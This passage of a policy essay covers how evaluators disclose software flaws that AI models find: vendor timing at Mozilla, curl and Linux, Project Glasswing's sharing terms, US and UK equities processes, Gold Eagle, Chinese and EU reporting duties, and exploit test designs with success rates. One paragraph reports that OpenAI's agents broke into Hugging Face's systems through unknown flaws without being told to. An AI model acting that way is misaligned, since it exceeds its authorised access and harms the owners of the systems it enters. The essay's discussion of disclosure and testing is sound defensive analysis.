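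Mozilla also had little need for exploits. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to judge severity. It rates a flaw by the type of crash and assumes that an attacker with enough effort could exploit it. An evaluator that finds the page flaw in the example could therefore send Mozilla a small crashing file and withhold the exploit. Anthropic did test whether Opus 4.6 could exploit the flaws Anthropic had reported. The model succeeded with two of them in several hundred attempts, in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

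By spring Mozilla was running the models itself, so the question of when an outside finder should publish no longer arose. Firefox 150 alone included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla made roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla's engineers write of "long days over the last few months".

OpenAI's report to Mozilla is a cleaner test of its policy. Its Preparedness team, which assesses dangerous capabilities, found a flaw in Firefox with GPT-5.5 during safety evaluations and reported it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-8390* (2026) reproduces the official record, which credits the team and dates from 12 May. OpenAI says Mozilla's patch came two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers demonstrate new exploits, and that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. If those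 entries depended on the same flaw, several other people already knew about it, and a slow schedule would have been a mistake. Mozilla acted quickly, so OpenAI did not need to impose a schedule.

The Firefox evidence is limited mainly because Mozilla has paid security staff and wanted the reports. Its experience is good evidence for letting a vendor choose the format and volume of reports, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a slow vendor has no deadline.

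### Maintainers who want fewer reports

curl is at the other extreme. Stenberg estimates that it runs in some thirty billion installations, yet no company owns it and a few maintainers handle its security reports. At first he objected mainly to their quality. Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported on a talk in which Stenberg described a slew of poor reports alongside AI tools that sometimes found flaws other tools had missed. curl closed its bug bounty at the start of February, partly to discourage what he called "slop".

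His complaint soon changed. "The slop situation is not a problem anymore," Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that April. The reports were now detailed and often correct, but there were far too many of them. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Halfway through one release cycle it already had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities, a record for the project. Stenberg wrote that a growing backlog takes "a mental toll", that his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

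Better reports therefore don't solve the problem, and may make it worse, because a maintainer can't safely skim a plausible one. In one small example, Mythos Preview's first scan of curl reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team spent some hours on them and decided that three were false positives, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real, low-severity flaw. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", though he also thinks projects that don't use AI tools are leaving flaws for attackers to find. curl is unusually well checked, and he acknowledged that the model might do better elsewhere.

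In July the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss* that the submission form would close on 1 July and reopen on 3 August, and that the team would ignore reports sent by email. curl assigns official identifiers to its own flaws, and the organisation that runs the identifier system warned him that its rules required a response to some critical flaws within 72 hours. He answered that someone else could assign identifiers in an emergency, but nobody had to. In *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) he called the break "possibly our best project decision in a long while".

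The backlog Stenberg feared did not appear either. In his weekly email of 8 August 2026, he counted seven reports since reopening, one of which was a confirmed vulnerability, again of low severity. A few days earlier, he had said he did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the month off, but that it would surprise him if they had.

A short deadline is hard to fit around a break like this. A finder who started a 30-day deadline on 1 July would have published before anyone at curl had agreed to read the report. Anthropic's plan to call in a coordinator after 15 days of silence would not have helped much, because the coordinator would have needed to reach the same few people.

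Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, said AI-assisted bug hunters had made its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a press report quoted in *Flooded Zones Part 2*. He wants finders to understand the flaw and send a patch. He also said that if someone found a bug with AI tools, "the chances are somebody else found it too". That counts against letting the vendor set the timing, because a flaw that several people have found is hard to keep secret indefinitely.

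Mozilla wanted all the reports at once, curl wanted a month without any and Torvalds wants patches, so an evaluator can't choose the right volume or format without asking. This is a strong argument for letting maintainers control how reports arrive, but a weaker one for leaving the publication date open. An evaluator could let curl decide how many reports to take each month and still set a publication deadline for each one, counted from when curl accepts it. Flaws not yet accepted would have no deadline, but users affected by an accepted flaw would at least know when the wait ends.

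### Confidentiality in Project Glasswing

Letting vendors decide when to publish does not settle whom else they may warn. This question arose in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, whose partners were often both finder and vendor. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that confidentiality terms in the partners' agreements kept them from sharing what they found.

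Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, objected in a letter to Anthropic, which his office reproduced in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026). "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote. He gave the example of a large hospital or utility that uses Mythos to find a flaw and has smaller neighbours running similar software. He accepted some vetting of who receives the information, and he asked OpenAI to allow the same sharing in its own restricted-access programme.

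Anthropic disputed part of this. Babu's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "never a specific Glasswing NDA" and reports that, according to the spokesperson, the partners had asked for confidentiality. They wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them, the spokesperson said. This is plausible, since a company with hundreds of unpatched flaws has good reason not to advertise them. However, this account of the partners' wishes comes from Anthropic, and terms that protect a partner's own secrets need not stop that partner from warning others.

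In the week before 18 May 2026, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their discretion. They may share these with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. Gottheimer said Anthropic had "done the right thing" and presented the change as a response to his letter. Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured.

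Security practitioners mostly welcomed the change. In *Anthropic Allows Glasswing Partners to Share Mythos-Based Findings* (Security Boulevard, 2026), Jacob Warner of the company Xcape said that hoarding findings among large technology firms had created "an untenable security imbalance". *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* (The Next Web) reported a criticism that the new terms do not resolve: the 40 to 50 organisations with access still see the findings first, and everyone else depends on what they choose to share.

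The new terms allow partners to share but do not require it. A browser vendor that found the kernel flaw with Mythos Preview could now warn hospitals that run the operating system, or say nothing. Sharing is also subject to "responsible-disclosure norms". Project Zero and OpenAI would both say they follow such norms, but they disagree about whether the hospitals should be told of a flaw on a fixed date even if it is still unpatched.

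## Telling governments, and letting them keep some flaws secret

Project Glasswing's partners may now share findings with government agencies as well as hospitals. Unlike most recipients, an agency may want both to protect its own country's computers from a flaw and to use the flaw to break into someone else's. Some governments have an equities process, named for the interests that different agencies have in the decision, to decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence, military or police use. An evaluator who tells an agency about the three flaws in the example therefore needs to know which parts of the government will see the report and what they may do with it.

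### The argument over keeping flaws

Few people object to warning a government early so that it can protect critical systems. The kernel flaw in the example has no patch until day 85. Before then, an agency that had been warned could advise hospitals and power companies to restrict who has an account on the affected machines, or to watch for signs of an attack. The evaluator can't easily do this itself, because it doesn't know which organizations run those machines.

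Letting the government keep a flaw secret is much more contentious. Spies and criminals use the same phones and browsers as everyone else, so an agency that wants to get into their devices often needs a flaw in software the public also uses. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the US rules in 2017, wrote of using some flaws against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight*, 2017). Some supporters add that letting police open a suspect's phone through an existing flaw does less harm than making manufacturers weaken the encryption on every phone. A country that discloses every flaw it finds also can't be sure that its rivals will do the same.

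Opponents reply that the flaw stays in every copy of the software, including those in the government's own ministries. The government can't warn users without revealing the flaw, so users face a risk they don't know about and never agreed to. The secret may also get out. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) recalled that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked top-secret attack tools belonging to the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency.

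Most people on both sides accept that a government should disclose the majority of the flaws it finds. They disagree about the rest, and much of that disagreement is about how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. AI models make this more likely, but they also change how useful a flaw is to an agency. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how faster discovery could reduce the number of exploits available to governments. An agency that is running short has more reason to want a model's findings before the vendor gets them. But it can also use a model itself to look for replacements, so the shortage may not last.

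### The US process, step by step

The US process grew out of doubts among the NSA's own hackers, who, according to Healey and Daniel's *After the Flood* (2026), thought some flaws were so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendor. The government wrote rules for such cases in 2010 but did not acknowledge them publicly until 2014, when it denied a press report that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. Further criticism for withholding flaws led the government to release a full charter on 15 November 2017, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017).

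The charter, the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), makes disclosure the default. The government may keep a flaw only if it has an "overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, police or national security purposes. A flaw qualifies for the process if the government has newly discovered it and it is not publicly known. The procedure then runs as follows:

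1. The agency that has the flaw notifies a secretariat, which the NSA provides. It describes the flaw, lists the affected products and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it.
2. Within one business day, the secretariat informs the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw has five business days to agree or disagree with the recommendation.
3. If they disagree, the agencies involved have seven business days to talk it through and look for a consensus.
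4. If that fails, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly or sooner if necessary. The board tries to reach a consensus and otherwise votes.
5. An agency that objects to the result has five business days to contest it, which sends the case up to the National Security Council's committees.
6. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that submitted the flaw normally tells the vendor, within seven business days when possible, and follows up on the fix. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board reconsiders it every year until the government discloses it, it becomes public or something else removes the danger.

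Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Justice Department and the Director of National Intelligence have obvious uses for flaws. The White House budget office and the Departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security, State and the Treasury have more reason to worry about the systems the flaws expose, although the Secret Service, which is part of Homeland Security, also investigates crimes.

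The members work from a list of questions. The defensive ones cover how widely people use the product, how much access an attacker would need, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether enough users would install a patch to outweigh the harm of telling attackers that the flaw exists. The members weigh the answers against the flaw's value for intelligence or police work, and consider whether the agency has another way to reach the same target. Two more groups of questions cover the government's relations with industry and with allied countries.

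The board can also choose a middle course. It can tell certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, limit how agencies use the flaw, inform allies in secret or alert the vendor indirectly. An evaluator who assumes that a government will either publish or stay silent may be wrong about who has been told what.

If no agency objects, the time limits add up to at most about two and a half weeks before the vendor can have the report. A disputed flaw that has to wait for a monthly meeting can take about nine weeks, even without an appeal. From January 2027 Anthropic will give vendors only 30 days to fix a serious flaw, so an evaluator with a deadline like that can't wait for the government to decide before telling the vendor.

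### What the process leaves out

One of the charter's exclusions that matter to evaluators covers flaws found through security research and intended for prompt disclosure. This makes sense, because a review would only delay a report that was going to the vendor anyway.

The charter also treats a flaw as publicly known once the vendor knows about it, even if nobody else does. An evaluator who tells the vendor first therefore keeps the flaw out of the process. An agency that hears about the flaw can still use it while the vendor works on a patch, because the charter only governs whether the government discloses flaws.

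The exception that critics like least covers flaws subject to agreements with partners, such as nondisclosure agreements, or involved in sensitive operations. Agencies keep their own lists of these flaws and report them to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. A classified annex sets out the details. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party for the use of a working exploit to get into the work iPhone of one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then explained that it had not bought the technical details of the flaw and so had nothing to submit for review.

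The charter is also only executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress. A 2017 bill to put the process into law did not pass. The Open Technology Institute had campaigned to reform what it called a "highly secretive process", and *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) nevertheless welcomed the charter's publication. This was a real improvement, since outsiders could finally see who took part and what they were supposed to consider, though they still can't see how the board applies those considerations to a particular flaw.

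### How many flaws the US government keeps

Published figures are limited. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91 per cent of the flaws that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. The rest included some that vendors had fixed before the NSA contacted them. The agency did not say how long it held the flaws before disclosing them, or whether it used them in the meantime.

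The government published its first annual count years later, reporting that it had disclosed 39 flaws to vendors or the public in fiscal year 2023. The board had first considered 29 of them that year and the other 10 in earlier years. The government had presumably kept those 10 at first, which is modest evidence that repeated reviews lead to disclosures. However, the unclassified report didn't say how many flaws were kept, so outsiders can't calculate what share the government retains. In 2016, before models could find thousands of flaws in a few weeks, Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the whole US stock was probably in the dozens, far smaller than many people had assumed.

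### Britain's process

Britain published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, runs it with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the public and companies on defence. The process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest.

A technical panel with experts from the intelligence agencies and the NCSC considers each flaw first. If the panel can't agree, the case goes to an Equity Board, which usually has a chair from the NCSC and can bring in other departments. A separate committee under the NCSC's chief executive oversees the process. In exceptional cases the chief executive can refer a decision to the director of GCHQ and, if necessary, the Foreign Secretary. The members consider how the flaw could be fixed, how much the agencies need it and how much harm it could do to British users. At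 least once a year, they review every flaw they have kept secret.

Having defenders chair the British process is a sensible response to the complaint about the NSA's role in the US one, but those defenders work for GCHQ. Departments that represent banks or power companies take part only when invited, whereas the US Treasury and Energy Departments have permanent seats. The British process also exempts flaws that an allied government assessed in a similar way before sharing them, so Britain need not review a flaw that the US government has already decided to keep secret. Other exemptions cover software that its vendor no longer supports and products that are insecure by design.

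### When a test finding enters the process

The charter dates from 2017 and has no clause on testing AI models. Whether it applies to the three flaws in the example depends on who ran the test and whom they told first.

A private developer that tests its own model is outside the process. OpenAI or Anthropic can report a flaw to the vendor without telling any agency, and the charter gives the government no right to demand the information. If the developer tells an agency before the vendor, the government could in principle submit the flaw for review. The exemption for research meant for prompt disclosure should prevent that, but the developer would be wise to state in its report to the agency that the vendor will get the same information on a specific date, so that the government has little to gain by keeping the flaw secret.

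It is harder to say how the rules apply to a government institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, signed agreements in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. CAISI's staff work for the government and their department has a seat on the board, so if they find a zero-day on a live target, the government seems to have discovered it. CAISI could reasonably treat its tests as research meant for prompt disclosure. But if its agreement with the developer limits what it may reveal, the flaw could instead fall under the exception for partner agreements, and the rest of the board would never see it. The testing agreement could prevent this by requiring CAISI to report every finding to the affected vendor.

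Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the science department rather than GCHQ. The published British process describes decisions within the intelligence community, so a flaw found by the institute would presumably enter that process only if the institute passed it on. The institute may have good reason to do so, since the NCSC is the natural place to get advice on a dangerous flaw. Before contacting the NCSC, the institute should decide whether it is asking for help with disclosure or handing the flaw over.

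A contractor's position depends on its client. When Irregular tests a model for OpenAI, its position is much the same as OpenAI's. The charter covers contractors working for the US government, so it would apply to the same tests if an agency had commissioned them. A company that works for both kinds of client needs to keep each client's findings separate, because it could otherwise give an agency a flaw that it had promised to report to a vendor.

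The charter most clearly applies when an intelligence agency runs the model itself, unless the agency can use the exception for sensitive operations. If the NSA found the chain and the charter applied, the NSA would submit the flaws, run the secretariat that circulates them and take part in the decision.

| Who ran the test | Does the US charter apply? | What could keep the flaw out of review |
|---|---|---|
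| Private developer | Not unless it tells an agency before the vendor | Telling the vendor first |
| CAISI | Probably | Research meant for prompt disclosure, or an agreement with the developer |
| Contractor | Only when it works for a US agency | An agreement that withholds the technical details |
| US intelligence agency | Yes | The exception for sensitive operations |

The board would probably consider the three flaws in the example's chain separately, because they have different uses. It might disclose both browser flaws, since a web page that can attack any visitor endangers millions of people. It might keep the kernel flaw secret, since an attacker can use it only after getting onto the machine. That would break the chain and still leave the agencies with a useful tool. Users would be safer than if the board kept all three flaws secret, but anyone who later found a new way through the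 browser could combine it with the kernel flaw.

### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026, two months after Mythos Preview was announced. The order gives the NSA a large part in testing AI models. The agency must work with the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and others to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can attack computers. The NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

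Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to require a licence. It also requires protections for the developer, including confidentiality and limits on use, but leaves the terms to a framework that officials had 60 days to design.

The order does not mention the equities process. If the NSA ran a covered model on current software during those 30 days and found a zero-day, the charter would presumably apply, because the order leaves existing authorities in place. The confidentiality terms are meant to protect the developer's model, but if they also cover the model's output, an agency might argue that the flaw falls under the exception for partner agreements. A developer could prevent this by insisting that the government report any flaw it finds with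 the model to the vendor, or at least submit it for review.

Outsiders can't tell whether any developer has obtained such a term. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a law firm briefing, the framework appeared to miss its 1 August deadline. The White House later said officials had finished it on time, but did not disclose its contents or who had reviewed it.

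Developers may also be less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by labelling it a supply chain risk, after the company insisted on keeping limits on the military use of its models. The dispute had nothing to do with zero-days, and the judge paused her ruling for a week so that the government could appeal. But a developer deciding whether to give the same department early access to a model will surely remember it. A bill from Senator Mark Warner would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties.

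### What became of Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). On 14 July the White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle and promised to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in and ranking reports from industry.

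The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that Gold Eagle was based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security. But SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not yet specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data. Gold Eagle has no power to make companies fix anything, and they don't have to report to it, as the National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) points out.

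A month later, the plan had become much smaller. A CISA fact sheet of 14 August described Gold Eagle as a way to sort reports before they reach VINCE, the existing platform where CERT/CC helps finders and vendors work together. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that meet the usual requirements then become cases in VINCE. Gold Eagle does not replace a vendor's own reporting channel, and CISA still wants finders to send ordinary reports straight to VINCE, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

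This narrower job is worth doing because maintainers have complained about the number of reports they receive, and a service that spots duplicates from several evaluators could spare them some work. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, considered the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Faegre Drinker mentions doubts that CERT/CC can handle so many reports and concerns that a single platform full of unpatched flaws could attract attackers.

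For an evaluator, the harder question is who else can read the reports. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* raised concerns about who would get access to the data and what they could use it for. The NSA helped form the clearinghouse, and the executive order doesn't bar intelligence agencies from using what the clearinghouse collects. The move to VINCE is somewhat reassuring, because VINCE exists to get reports to vendors, and once a vendor knows about a flaw, nobody can keep the flaw from it. But an agency could still read a report on its way to the vendor and use the flaw before the patch came out. A public commitment that Gold Eagle's reports will not go to anyone engaged in offensive operations would help. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* suggests why the government might want to make one: the clearinghouse will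 succeed only if companies trust it enough to share what they find.

Companies also worry about being held liable for what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives them some protection when they share information about threats and defences, but that protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. The Wiley Rein alert advised companies that were unsure whether they were covered to consider contractual protection as well. An evaluator would be wise to get such protection in writing before uploading a large batch of findings.

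### Whether the US process can cope

Healey and his co-author Michael Daniel argue that AI will soon discover so many flaws that the United States should move beyond its present process for deciding which ones to keep for offensive operations. Daniel's view carries some weight because he oversaw that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator and publicly defended it after Heartbleed.

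The numbers give their argument some force. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in all of fiscal year 2023, while Anthropic alone had sent 5,087 reports by early November 2026. If an agency used a similar model and submitted 500 flaws in a month, every other agency would have five business days to work out which ones affected its own systems or operations. Officials could not examine them all carefully, so they would probably accept the submitting agency's recommendation in most cases. Each flaw the board decided to keep secret would also add to the yearly reviews.

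Keeping flaws secret may also be getting riskier. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, suggests that AI could return the world to a time when widespread flaws, rather than stealthy intrusions, caused most incidents. He was working at an investment bank in January 2003 when the SQL Slammer worm spread so fast that the bank cut itself off from the internet for a week. If outbreaks like that become common again, patching a flaw in popular software will do more to protect the public than it did when stealthy spying was the main danger.

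However, the process could handle a flood of flaws better than these numbers suggest. Most of the flaws that a model finds are of little use to an intelligence agency, so agencies can disclose them without dispute. The government could automatically release whole classes of flaws, such as those in open-source software that hospitals rely on, and leave the board to review only the few that an agency wants to keep. Rapid7, a security company, wants the government to update the process as part of a wider set of reforms. Automatic release seems a reasonable first step, because it would preserve the charter's main achievement of giving agencies responsible for defence a say before anyone keeps a flaw. But the government would need to set a firm limit on how many flaws an agency may hold back for individual review, because an agency with a good enough model could otherwise bring back the backlog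 by asking to keep more of what it finds.

### Duties to report in China and the European Union

China requires companies to report flaws to the government, whereas the US and British processes only govern what officials do with flaws they already have. Under rules that took effect on 1 September 2021, a company that provides hardware or software in China must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The report must identify the product and version and describe the flaw's technical features, the harm it could do and how far it extends. The ministry passes reports on to other state bodies, including one under the Ministry of Public Security.

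The two-day duty applies to the vendor, and independent finders in China don't have to report to the state, although the rules encourage it. They generally may not publish before the vendor has a patch, or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation other than the vendor. A Chinese evaluator could therefore report the browser flaws in the example to a US browser vendor, but could not ask CERT/CC for help if the vendor ignored the report. The authorities have also put pressure on a finder. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a common logging tool, to the US foundation that maintains the software. According to Chinese press reports, the ministry then suspended its information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told it promptly.

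Microsoft suggested in 2022 that these rules had probably contributed to increased use of zero-days by hackers linked to the Chinese state. The timing fits, but outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report. Either way, evaluators outside China should assume that a detailed report to a vendor with Chinese operations may reach the government there two days later, long before there is a patch. If the kernel vendor in the example has Chinese operations, the evaluator could start by sending a description and a minimal proof of concept, leaving out the working exploit and the browser flaws.

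The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a much narrower duty. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. According to *Policy Pulse*, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty applies to any manufacturer that sells in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and covers products it sold before the duty began.

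This rule doesn't require an evaluator who has only found a flaw, or the vendor they tell about it, to report it. Under the Act, a flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on a system without the owner's permission, and a test on the evaluator's own machines doesn't meet that definition. Anyone may report other flaws voluntarily.

An early draft of the Act had raised the same worry as Gold Eagle. In October 2023 more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that governments would get a store of unpatched flaws, and asked the EU to forbid agencies from using them for intelligence or surveillance. The final text lets the national teams delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the number of copies, but it does not contain the ban the experts wanted.

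Tests that go wrong are a harder case. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission, though nobody had told them to attack the company. The reporting duty did not yet apply. If the same thing happened today, the maker of the flawed software would have 24 hours to decide whether an AI agent under test is a "malicious actor". Probably only the evaluator would have logs that could help.

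## Testing without creating a live exploit

All of these procedures begin once the evaluator holds something dangerous. The fourth view is that the evaluator should choose a test that leaves nothing dangerous behind, so that there is no exploit for anyone to steal or for a government to ask for. Testing on prepared software also gives every model the same task, so evaluators can compare models and repeat the test later.

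An evaluator can avoid creating a live exploit by using old software with patched flaws, planting flaws, switching off some of the target's protections, or asking the model to stop at a proof of concept. Many tests combine several of these methods, though each limits what the test can show about live targets. Several academic groups use such methods. Wang and colleagues write in CyberGym's ethics statement that they took every flaw from public repositories and used only those patched at least three months earlier, so that the dataset would pose no immediate risk.

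### Old versions with patched flaws

An evaluator who tests a model on a known flaw in an old version has nothing to report and no publication date to negotiate, because the vendor has already fixed the flaw. For a chain like the one in the three-flaw example, the evaluator could install a browser and an operating system from a year or two ago and ask the model to combine three flaws that the vendors have since patched.

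The evaluator would still have to guard the exploit, because many machines won't have the update installed. The model may also write a better exploit than any the public has seen. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a patched V8 flaw, while the public exploits for it worked only some of the time. Reliability matters a lot to people who buy and sell exploits, because an attacker may get only one attempt.

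The danger falls as users update, but deciding when it has fallen far enough is a judgement call. CyberGym sets a minimum of three months after the patch. Carlini and colleagues published full walkthroughs of exploits for Linux flaws that had been patched for over a year. Those exploits also needed a setting that most hardened machines disable.

Evaluators also need to check that the patch worked. Wang and colleagues found 18 incomplete patches in 15 projects, and one of those flaws still affected the latest version. Evaluators have to treat such a flaw much like a zero-day, even though it was listed as fixed.

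Tests on old flaws are weaker evidence of whether a model can find new ones. CyberGym normally gives the agent a written description of each flaw. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced about 9 per cent of the flaws with the description, but only 3.5 per cent without it. A model may also reproduce an answer from its training data. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit old Linux flaws, it referred in a few cases to previously published walkthroughs. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference in success rates between flaws disclosed before and after a model's training data ended, but they checked only four models, none of which solved more than 13 per cent of the tasks in either group.

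### Planted flaws

An evaluator can instead insert a flaw into its own copy of a program. Nobody else runs that copy, so the evaluator has no vendor to warn, and an exploit for the planted flaw should work nowhere else. The evaluator mainly has to keep the altered program out of real use.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025, using mostly planted flaws. Teams built AI systems to find and patch flaws in open-source programs without human help. In *SoK*, a study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) explain that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on real ones, so that the AI models could not have seen them in training.

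But planted flaws can be too easy to find. Fuzzing, the standard technique of feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, was enough to find 34 of the 63 flaws planted for the final. A few others were backdoors labelled with the word "flag". Heavily used software has already been fuzzed for years, so its remaining flaws are mostly ones that fuzzing misses. So a model could find most of the planted flaws in a program but none of the real ones.

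### Protections switched off

An evaluator can remove some of the target's defences for the test, such as the random placement of code in memory, which makes the code harder for an attacker to locate, or the browser's sandbox. The resulting exploit should fail against a normal installation. The flaw is still present there, so the evaluator still has to report it if it is new. An attacker who already has a way out of the sandbox could also use the exploit as the first part of an exploit chain.

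The Firefox 147 test combines missing protections with patched flaws. It grew out of Anthropic's work with Mozilla, in which Opus 4.6 found crashes in that version's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model, describes the procedure:

1. The model works in a container with a stand-alone copy of the JavaScript engine, set up to imitate the process in which Firefox handles a web page.
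2. It receives crashes in 50 categories and an instruction to start from one of them.
3. It has to work out which crashes an attacker could use, then write an exploit that reads a secret and copies it to another directory. JavaScript alone can't do this.
4. Anthropic runs five trials for each category, 250 in total, and grades each one as no progress, partial control or full code execution.

Mythos Preview wrote working exploits in 181 trials, or 72 per cent. In 29 more, it gained register control, meaning it could set values in the processor's small storage slots, but it did not get its code to run. Opus 4.6 wrote only two working exploits in the earlier runs.

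Mozilla had fixed the flaws in Firefox 148 before Anthropic turned the task into this formal test. In the original runs, Ben Asher and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 flaws that Anthropic had already reported to Mozilla, but they don't say whether users had the fixes by then. The model's two exploits may therefore have been for flaws that were still unpatched in users' browsers.

Like the earlier runs, the test left out Firefox's process sandbox and other defences that Anthropic does not list. None of the 181 exploits had to get past these defences, so an attacker would also have needed at least a sandbox escape to take over a computer running Firefox 147.

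The exploits also covered very few flaws. Almost all successful runs used the same two, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic repeated the test without those two. Across both versions of the test, Mythos Preview exploited four distinct flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6. Anyone storing the results therefore has many versions of a few exploits, all aimed at people who have not updated Firefox.

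The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at writing exploits, but weak evidence that it could take over an up-to-date browser. Anthropic's evidence for that came from its tests on live browsers. Anthropic was still using the Firefox 147 test in September 2026, when its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported results on it. As the test ages, exploits written for it become less dangerous, but newer models are more likely to have been trained on descriptions of the flaws.

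*ExploitGym* gives a better idea of how much missing protections matter. It first gave each model two hours per flaw with protections off, then repeated the successful tasks with standard protections on. Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4 from 54 to 3. Mythos Preview succeeded about three times as often as GPT-5.4 with protections off, and fifteen times as often with them on. The second ratio rests on only three successes by GPT-5.4, but it suggests that removing protections can hide the differences between models that matter most against real systems.

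### Stopping at a proof of concept

Tests such as CyberGym require only an input that crashes the target program. If the flaw behind the crash is new, the evaluator still has to report it and keep the details secret, but has no working exploit to guard.

Inputs that only cause a crash can still be dangerous. In one *ExploitGym* task, GPT-5.4 received a five-line proof of concept that crashed only a debug build of V8, a version meant for developers. On the normal version, the input produced an ordinary error message. GPT-5.4 still turned the flaw into full code execution on the normal version, although it failed once the researchers switched the protections back on. If an evaluator keeps unreported crashes in an open folder, a thief with a good model may have most of what they need to build an exploit.

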